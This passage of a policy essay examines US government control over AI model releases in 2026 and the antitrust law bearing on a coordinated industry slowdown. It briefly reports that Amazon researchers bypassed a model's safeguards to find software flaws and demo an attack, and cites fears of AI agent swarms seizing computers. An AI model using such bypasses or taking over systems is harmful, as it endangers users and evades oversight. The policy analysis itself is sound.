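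The inconsistency is real, but Masnick's explanation is speculative. Calacanis was describing investors in general and said the view wasn't necessarily his own. Andreessen and Horowitz complained that they didn't get to see Biden himself, but they had met several of his most senior officials and may have disliked what they heard.

Around the time of the order against Anthropic, Andreessen published a long satirical post that argued against AI regulation and then for it, both in exaggerated language. In the post, regulators would have banned horse-drawn carriages, and a vast compliance industry would have brought order and safety. Coinlive, which relayed a summary of the post, says he drew no single conclusion. He was evidently still making fun of regulation, but with much less alarm than he had expressed about Biden's officials, who had not taken any model off the market.

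Sacks was more consistent. In May 2026, before the restrictions, he warned Trump that even a voluntary testing programme could become a de facto licensing regime and slow releases, according to a *Politico* story cited by Fortune (2026). He also worried that a later president could easily make the tests compulsory. Trump put off signing the order but signed a version of it in June.

The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) criticised both the safety advocates, who had spent years asking for restrictions and then objected to the ones they got, and prominent technology investors, who had told people to vote for Trump to avoid such restrictions. He himself objected that unqualified officials were banning and unbanning products "with no process or transparency". A licensing statute would at least have had to specify what a company must do to get a licence, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI could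 not find out what was required of them in June 2026.

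## US government control over model releases in 2026, and the merging of state and corporate power

In June 2026 the Trump administration took two of Anthropic's AI models off the market and delayed the launch of one of OpenAI's, although no law required a licence to release a model. Earlier in the year the administration had blacklisted Anthropic in a contract dispute with the military. These events are the best evidence so far on whether licensing would merge corporate and state power, as its critics say.

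### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its limits on military use and permit "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and against lethal autonomous warfare. It did not think Claude could handle autonomous warfare reliably, and thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

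On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary), gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The court later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Amodei refused on February 26.

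In a social media post the next afternoon, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The post cited no statute. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Agencies began to comply that day. On February 28 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude.

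Hegseth formally applied the label in early March under two procurement laws. One, section 3252, lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an adversary might sabotage them. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic sued under each law in a different court, and the results conflicted.

On August 27 the California district court ruled that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government, had given it no chance to respond first, and had misused section 3252. The judge doubted that the officials really feared sabotage. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had written to Amodei on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal decision, that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

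The federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the exclusion under the 2018 law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. The majority also found that Anthropic had received a fair chance to contest the decision, and wrote that balancing the risks was up to the president and the Secretary of War.

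The judges seemed to disagree about how much control Anthropic had. In the California case, the government could not rebut evidence that the company cannot watch, change or shut down a model once it is running on military systems. The appeals court stressed that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Both could be true, since Anthropic may have trained a model to refuse some requests before delivering it. But the refusals described in the California ruling occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

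On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

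None of this stopped Anthropic from releasing models. The Pentagon was acting as a customer, although Hegseth's ban on dealings between Anthropic and contractors went much further than choosing another supplier.

### The June executive order

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. When Anthropic wanted to increase their number from about 50 to 120, the White House objected on security grounds, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. But the National Security Agency (NSA) was itself using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products while other officials were removing Anthropic's models from government systems. In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would let the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examine their models early.

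Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI on May 21 but rejected the draft hours beforehand. On June 2 he signed a weaker version, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The lobbying firm BGR (2026) called it a "workable starting point". Trump relied on his general authority as president and named no statute that gave him power over AI models.

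Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the government helps pick. Section 3(c) rules out using this part of the order to create compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary system could miss important models if their developers declined to take part.

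### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group working on cyber defence. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. The company couldn't check its users' nationalities at short notice, so it turned both versions off for everyone.

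Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which imposes export controls on one company immediately and without public comment. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he cited a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a regulation meant to keep goods from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

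In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the legal theory was plausible for a model's weights, and perhaps for dangerous answers, but far from clear for all foreign use. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog was more sceptical, because Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention particular answers. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to cancel the order. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

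The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards. Sacks said the method made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the researchers had only got Fable to find some software flaws and demonstrate an attack on one of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic ran those tests itself, but if the results are right, keeping Fable off the market did little to protect anyone from this method.

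On June 26 Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he lifted the controls on both versions, which had lasted 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important models, staff to help its testers, and computing power for testing and research.

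### The request to OpenAI and the secret framework

Shortly before OpenAI was due to launch GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked it to limit the release to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. The White House did not rely on any legal power, so OpenAI was formally free to refuse. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 offered GPT-5.6 to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. It said this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default". The administration approved a general release on July 8.

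The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI must have had the order against Anthropic in mind. That seems likely, since Lutnick had issued it only two weeks earlier. OpenAI said that a limited launch was the best route to a wider one. If officials could block the wider launch, that explanation is nearly the same as the Center's.

The June order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary review process, and an official said they had finished on time. But Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favours large companies, because they had read the framework while the government had largely left out open-source developers. A coalition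 of groups from the left and the right asked for the framework to be published.

The framework was still secret in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) listed things outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covered and whether companies could still share models with foreign governments. The White House had also reached a separate accord with AI companies in September.

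There are good reasons to keep some of the hacking tests secret. A published test might help attackers, and developers could train a model to pass it. But these reasons don't apply to deadlines, the grounds for refusing a release or the appeals process, and a start-up needs to know those things before it spends money on a model.

### Favours in return for permission

Critics fear that a government able to stop a release could demand military cooperation or political loyalty in return for allowing it. Hegseth's ultimatum was a demand for military cooperation. But he made it as a customer, months before the government stopped any release, so a government can evidently put heavy pressure on an AI company without a licensing system.

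Control over model releases would have given Hegseth a much stronger threat. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.15 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic told the appeals court that Hegseth's ban on dealing with contractors might cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But Anthropic kept most of its customers and was able to refuse. The June order cut off all its customers from its newest models within hours. If Hegseth had been able to do that in February, Anthropic might have had to give in.

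There is no public evidence that anyone made such a demand in June. Anthropic's published promises concern testing, safeguards and shared information, which a regulator might reasonably ask for. The company announced no change to its two limits on military use and kept fighting the Pentagon in court. According to Fortune (2026), however, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable had "alignment" with US interests. He may have meant only the new filter, but the phrase is vague enough to cover unpublished conditions.

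The evidence on political loyalty is stronger for February than for June. Trump's post called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". In the memo justifying the supply chain label, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk it posed had grown. Complaints to reporters do not obviously make software easier to sabotage. The appeals court nevertheless accepted that the Pentagon's real concern was the contract.

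In June, Hegseth celebrated the order against Fable as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. But within two weeks, the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had signed its own deal with the Pentagon just after Hegseth cut off Anthropic. Fable was already on sale when officials learned of Amazon's method, which may explain why the government issued an order to Anthropic but only a request to OpenAI. Officials may have enjoyed restricting Anthropic, but they probably had a security reason too.

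Secrecy makes later abuses hard for outsiders to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines the government naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner, but not the Democratic National Committee, so that only one party has the newest model before an election. Platformer reports that some critics also expect officials to block models whose answers they consider "woke". Nobody has reported that either has happened.

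### Companies' influence over the government

Hegseth feared the opposite, that a company would gain power over the state. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. If that is true, the Pentagon had a serious objection, because no military wants to need a supplier's permission during an operation.

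The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon would have been far more serious if the Pentagon had had no other supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many others, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to one of them. If only two or three companies had licences, the Pentagon could hardly do without any of them, and none of them could safely refuse the government that issued its licence. The plutonium contractors of the 1940s were in roughly that position, because the AEC was their only customer.

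Officials needed Mythos, but that did not give Anthropic much power over them. The company says it worked closely with several agencies from April onwards, while they were developing the approach in the June order, and it may have influenced how they wrote the rules. Yet ten days after Trump signed the order, another part of the government shut down Anthropic's best models.

Individual people and companies with good access had more influence. Sacks had already moved from his White House job to an advisory council when his warning reportedly led Trump to drop the May draft. Amazon's research led to the June restriction, although Amazon is one of Anthropic's main investors and suppliers and so had little reason to hurt it. A company that wanted to hurt a rival could use the same route. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that every safeguard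 the industry now uses can be bypassed in some circumstances. Competitors will therefore nearly always have something to report, and without a standard for how serious a bypass must be, an official could treat almost any report as grounds for a ban.

Both dangers are real, but in 2026 the government had much more power over the companies than they had over it. The government held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that licensing would supposedly protect. This weakens the case of critics who describe licensing mainly as benefiting the leading developers.

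### Published standards, audits and limits on the president

In his article for the Center for American Progress, Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model quickly. He wants Congress to provide a temporary power to do so, with required disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to override the president.

Disclosure would probably have helped most in June. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security problem, and Anthropic had to work out from conversations and a report what it was supposed to have done wrong. If the government had been required to give its reasons in writing, independent researchers could have checked within days whether other models did the same thing. Officials could have shown a judge any details too dangerous to publish.

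Court review is often too slow. The restriction on Fable lasted 18 days, but Anthropic waited 200 days for the Washington appeals court's decision on the Pentagon label, even though the court had sped up the case. In April, that court had refused to suspend the label in the meantime, partly because the country was at war. A right to go to court would be useful only if the court had to rule within days.

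A congressional override would be weaker still. Congress can normally overrule a president only by passing a law, which the president can veto, so it would usually need two-thirds of both chambers. A better rule would make any restriction expire after a fixed period unless Congress voted to extend it.

Dean Ball, who joined a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, proposes published criteria and outside audits. With published criteria, Anthropic would have known before it released Fable what kind of bypass the government would not tolerate. An outside audit could have given both sides a finding that neither controlled, although auditors may go easy on a company that chooses and pays them. ARI proposes that the government do the checking at first, because there is no established market of private auditors, and always be able to step in if private auditors fail.

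Since June, Anthropic has been drafting a scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which gives an idea of what such criteria might look like. It would score a bypass on four things:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily others could find it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score very low on the first, because weaker models could do the same work. A government that used the scale would at least have to explain why it banned a model over a low score. But large developers are writing the scale, so it has the same weakness Khan found in OpenAI's proposal, where the companies would help define what counts as dangerous.

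### Whether a statute would reduce the power or make it permanent

Rozenshtein wants Congress to write meaningful standards and a defined process into law. Amodei had asked for something similar days before the June order, including protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The argument is that fixed criteria leave officials less room to reward friends and punish enemies.

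The two Pentagon cases partly support this argument. Under section 3252, Hegseth had to consult certain officials, put his decision in writing and find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The California judge could review each requirement, and the government conceded procedural errors. Under the 2018 law, the Washington appeals court deferred to the Pentagon's view of the security risk. Specific steps gave a judge something to check, whereas a general test such as "a risk to national security" could leave officials almost as free as they were in June.

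Opponents reply that a statute would also make the power permanent. The June restriction rested on a doubtful reading of export law, and a later president could abandon the secret framework as quickly as Trump abandoned Biden's order. A licensing law would pass to every later president, including one who wanted to abuse it, and the agency and the licensed companies would both have reasons to defend it. Nuclear law partly supports this worry, since the restricted data category Congress created in 1946 still exists. But Congress ended the government's monopoly on reactors after eight years and later broke up the AEC.

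The president's existing permanent powers over AI companies weaken this objection. Lutnick's order relied on a 2018 law, and Hegseth threatened to use a 1950 law. Both laws would remain in force if Congress rejected licensing, so people who want to keep presidents from controlling AI releases would have to narrow them as well as oppose a new agency such as the one Representative Ro Khanna proposed.

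Supporters of licensing have the same problem, because if Congress passed a careful licensing law and left export controls alone, a president who could not meet the new criteria could send another letter like Lutnick's. Conner's proposal deals with this by applying its safeguards to any restriction on a model, whatever legal authority the president uses. Congress could do that without creating licences, and could add an expiry date so that a later Congress would have to decide whether to keep the power.

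## The AI companies' request to coordinate a slowdown, and cartel law

In the summer and autumn of 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said that AI might be advancing too fast and that they would find it hard to slow down unless they did so together. Competition law is an obstacle, because rivals who agree to hold back their products may count as a cartel, even if they do it for safety.

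### The petition and Amodei's essay

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as SmarterX quotes it. Automated AI development means using AI systems to build their successors. The signers wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

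Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signers. Company leaders who signed included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Safe Superintelligence's head Ilya Sutskever, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a general sense among the people building AI that progress might soon require a slowdown, but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

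Amodei went further on September 12. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly, and gave two reasons. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next ones. The Hugging Face attack also alarmed him, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

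He proposed that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outsiders confirm they had. When others called for a pause in 2023, he had thought it made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access employees have, so they could examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

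Amodei thought the second step would need the government's help because some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". He wanted the government to mediate between the companies "or at least enable" their discussions. He wrote that it need not take part, but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Huamani (2026) quotes both passages in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Such a waiver would let the companies discuss a speed limit, but might not let them adopt one.

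### How the other companies replied

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, all broadly agreed in public the same day. Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. On September 14 he added that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law before starting work. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

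Mark Zuckerberg did not want to join what Hoffman called an "AI OPEC", although Meta's chief AI scientist had signed the July petition. President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation, called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy", and wondered why companies would ask for rules that could bankrupt them. Senator Josh Hawley, who had proposed licensing AI developers in 2023, said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate under an antitrust exemption.

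### How courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits only agreements "in restraint of trade". If Anthropic slows down because it is worried, it breaks no competition law, even if OpenAI sees this and separately decides to do the same.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Two car makers that develop a safer brake together might well pass this test. But courts condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", without hearing the companies' reasons, including agreements to fix prices or limit output. The Supreme Court has explained that such agreements are almost always harmful, so judges need not examine each one. Prosecutors also treat these kinds of agreement as crimes.

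In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks a joint pause could easily fall into the second group. Competitors would be promising each other to stop developing and releasing products, much as oil producers might promise to pump less. But AI companies that slowed down could still sell as much access to their existing models as customers wanted, so they would be limiting improvement rather than quantity. Judges usually reserve automatic condemnation for practices they know well, so a judge might weigh this agreement's effects instead.

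The companies might lose even then. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good, and an industry could not excuse itself by arguing that competition was dangerous. AI companies would have to make a similar argument. Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient with them, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who never bought anything from an AI company. But a company that relied on this leniency would risk years of litigation.

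### Where immunity could come from

Congress could pass an exemption permitting the companies to make certain agreements. It could also order them to slow down. If a statute required every developer to stop work when a model showed a specified dangerous ability, the companies would be obeying the law, not conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, though he does not expect it soon. An agency's order could have the same effect if Congress had given the agency the power to issue it.

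Informal approval from officials is much weaker protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices pointed out that federal officials had known about their scheme, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. When the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, OpenAI could agree safely because it was acting alone. If four companies agreed on a common release schedule because officials had informally asked them to, all four could face a lawsuit.

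The Defense Production Act already gives the president a way to protect such an agreement. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and companies that follow the agreed terms have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power during the Covid pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. It would have to supervise a slowdown agreement, though, and Trump has shown no wish to sponsor one.

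Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases of the 1960s, competitors can also jointly ask the government for a law without breaking competition law, even if their aim is to hurt a rival. The doctrine protects only the request, so the leading AI companies could campaign for a legal limit on the pace of AI development, but they couldn't agree among themselves to follow one while they waited for Congress.

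### Threat information, safety tests and a joint halt

The companies' legal risk depends on what they agree to do. Suppose Anthropic tells OpenAI that a group of customers is copying its model by distillation. The message contains no prices or release dates, and it helps OpenAI protect its own product. A court would probably judge this kind of exchange by its effects and accept it. The danger begins if the companies then agree not to serve the suspected customers, which is a boycott. A start-up they had wrongly suspected could lose every leading supplier at once.

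Shared safety tests are also fairly easy to defend, because competitors in many industries write technical standards together. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, one suggested that a standards organisation could handle AI safety under existing law, and the companies have since turned to a standards body of their own. Another warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards and called them safety measures. An example would be a test that only a company with thousands of engineers could run. The risk also grows if the companies promise not to release any model that fails a shared test, because they are then agreeing on what to keep off the market.

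A joint halt is the hardest case. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it. The other developers are told, and they stop work on similar models until someone finds a fix. For example, if Google's model failed a test for helping to make biological weapons, OpenAI would have to stop work on a similar model that had not failed any test.

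The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit themselves. If each decides for itself whether to stop, there is little to sue over, but also little reason to expect that any will stop. If they sign a contract with each other, a court could rule it illegal outright. Under a middle option, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. Felstead finds this more defensible, though one company's failure would still hold back another's product. He points out that the commitments, notices, inspections and penalties that make a pause work are also the evidence a plaintiff would use to prove an illegal agreement.

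Amodei's second step combines common standards with limits on the rate of progress. The companies could probably defend the standards under cartel law but might not be able to defend the limits, so he was right that at least part of his plan needed legal protection.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On September 18, 2026, six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They sued on behalf of all paying subscribers in the country. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make subscriptions worth less. They want a jury trial, an order to stop the coordination, and treble damages (three times the loss they can prove).

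The plaintiffs, who have no leaked emails or secret witnesses, say the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. They trace the coordination back to the July petition, whose signers had acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. They also argue that Amodei knew the plan was legally risky because he asked for a waiver, and they cite Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence that OpenAI meant to go ahead anyway.

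The plaintiffs object to private rivals deciding together how fast AI should improve. They do not claim that the safety fears are fake, and they accept that each company may slow down by itself and that all of them may lobby for regulation or an exemption.

The theory is coherent, but the public statements may not amount to an agreement. Amodei described a slowdown that would need the government's support, which suggests he did not think the companies had already agreed to one. Altman's remark about not waiting concerned work on safety requirements, and he did not promise to delay any model. Lehane's admission is more useful to the plaintiffs, because it shows three of the four companies were already working together. The plaintiffs would still need to show that this work concerned the speed of development, not only tests. They would also have to prove a loss, which will be difficult if none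 of the companies has slowed down.

Even a successful claim might not cost the companies much. If 10 million subscribers each paid $20 a month, and a court decided that slower progress had made a year's subscription worth 5 per cent less, the loss would be $120 million and the trebled damages $360 million. That is about 0.5 per cent of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its recent rate. The companies probably have more to fear from a court order, state attorneys general and further lawsuits. Nobody has yet reported a ruling in the case.

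### The Banks-Schiff bill

Congress already had a bill for a narrower exemption, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced on July 23. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Banks's office, presents it mainly as a defence against Chinese spying, the theft of models and distillation. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides lead the effort in the House.

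Companies could share information and help each other against these threats. They would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action, according to a one-page summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and monopolisation would stay illegal.

The exemption would be a defence in court. According to PolicyRisk, a company that was sued would have to show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and only for security. The attorney general could still ask a judge to stop the conduct. The government would keep the companies' notices secret, which makes sense for details of an attack but would make it harder for a start-up to learn that its competitors had been discussing it.

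The bill would cover threat information well, but probably not Amodei's slowdown. His main fear is that companies will lose control of their own systems, and the bill is about adversaries who steal or misuse them. An amendment that Latta offered in the House (the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*) would also exempt companies that exchange information to coordinate ways of reducing security risks "via delaying". That wording could permit rivals to agree on when to hold something back.

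Senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). None of these measures had become law when the plaintiffs filed *Buist*.

### Whether the companies need an exemption

Matt Stoller, who writes a newsletter about monopolies, objects that an exemption is unnecessary and would serve the companies' own interests. Hanley and Rao agree, and think the companies can hold properly structured safety talks without one. The lawyer Evan Miller also writes, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that the law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

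Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts also opposed an exemption, and many preferred guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. A company can already ask the Justice Department to state, in a business review letter, whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. According to a Mercatus Center submission, the two agencies asked in February 2026 for comments on new guidance for collaboration between competitors, which would build on guidelines from 2000 that they had withdrawn. One of the Chamber's experts worried that if agencies could trade off competition against safety at all, officials might then excuse cartels for whatever other social goal was in fashion.

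Supporters of an exemption reply that legal uncertainty does harm even when the companies would win in court. Lawfare argues that the mere possibility of an investigation can stop a cautious company from cooperating. Just Security backs the Banks-Schiff bill because researchers may discover a risk that affects several companies and have little time to act. Congress accepted a similar argument in 2015, when it protected companies that share information about cyberattacks. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead 2025) extends the argument to joint testing and pooled resources.

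*Buist* gives this reply some support. The plaintiffs treat a public question about the law as evidence of guilt, which would lead any company's lawyers to advise silence. Agency guidance would not fully solve the problem, since a business review letter does not stop consumers or state governments from suing. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind worked together for weeks without an exemption, so legal uncertainty can't have deterred them completely.

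The charge of self-interest is harder to settle. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown could preserve its lead and save it money on research. Amodei wrote that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is an honest description of what the companies would gain, and it is also what would worry a competition lawyer. Yet OpenAI, which Karpf thought Anthropic was beating, also supported the idea, even though a slowdown would make it harder for OpenAI to catch up.

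Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that in October the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging". By then the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, a much broader request than the waiver for "conversations" that Amodei had described in September.

The critics are mostly right about threat information and safety tests, for which clearer guidance and perhaps a narrow bill should be enough. Their case is weaker if they mean that existing law permits a joint slowdown, because it may well not. But a company that needs permission to restrain its competitors is asking for a great deal of trust, and a law requiring the slowdown would give the public the same benefit without letting the companies set the terms.

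### Why a slowdown agreement might not hold

Cartels tend to collapse because each member does best when it cheats and the others don't. As a hypothetical example, suppose two AI companies would each earn $10 billion a year if both slowed down, and $8 billion if both raced, because racing is expensive. If only one raced, it would take customers from the other and earn $14 billion, leaving the other with $4 billion. Each company would therefore earn more by racing, whatever the other did.

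| | Company B slows down | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| Company A slows down | A earns $10 billion | A earns $4 billion |
| Company A races | A earns $14 billion | A earns $8 billion |

Suppose two AI companies agree to slow down, but each would earn $4 billion more by racing, whatever the other does. Both then race, and each earns $2 billion less than if both had kept to the agreement. Something like this may have happened in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked every laboratory to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused.

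Inspection can make cheating unprofitable. Company A would earn $20 billion over a two-year slowdown by keeping its word. If it cheated, and Company B took a year to notice and then raced too, Company A would earn $22 billion. If an evaluator working inside Company A exposed the cheating after a month, it would earn only about $16.5 billion. Embedded evaluators are therefore essential to Amodei's plan, and rivals would have to trust their verdicts without seeing most of the evidence, as readers of METR's October study of Anthropic had to.

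Even quick detection might not deter cheating, because if AI systems are speeding up AI research, a company that cheats briefly could gain a lasting lead. In the example, once that lead was worth more than $2 billion a year, cheating would be profitable no matter how soon the others found out. The table counts only profits, however, and executives who really believe that a race could end in disaster have another reason to keep an agreement. Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

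Another difficulty is that companies outside the agreement, such as Meta, could keep going at full speed and take customers from those that had slowed down. Chinese developers, whom no American agreement binds, could do the same. If they were six months behind and the American companies halved their pace, the Chinese developers would catch up in a year, or in six months if the American companies stopped completely.

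The gap might close more slowly than that, because a developer that relies on distilling American models would have less to copy if those models stopped improving. Amodei also wants to keep the chip export controls that hold Chinese developers back. Even so, the size of the companies' lead would limit how long they could slow down without being overtaken, unless China agreed to slow down too. These outside developers would also limit the harm to consumers, since a subscriber tired of waiting for a better Claude could switch to another company's model.

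By November, Amodei was putting more weight on legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he again called a pause infeasible and undesirable, and proposed a federal law that would include speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves. Such a law would apply to Meta even if Zuckerberg objected, and a company that cheated would be penalized by the government instead of merely breaking a promise to its rivals. The law would also remove most of the antitrust problem, but it would not cover developers in China, for whom Amodei still relies on diplomacy and export controls.

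## The companies' own standards body and the White House accord

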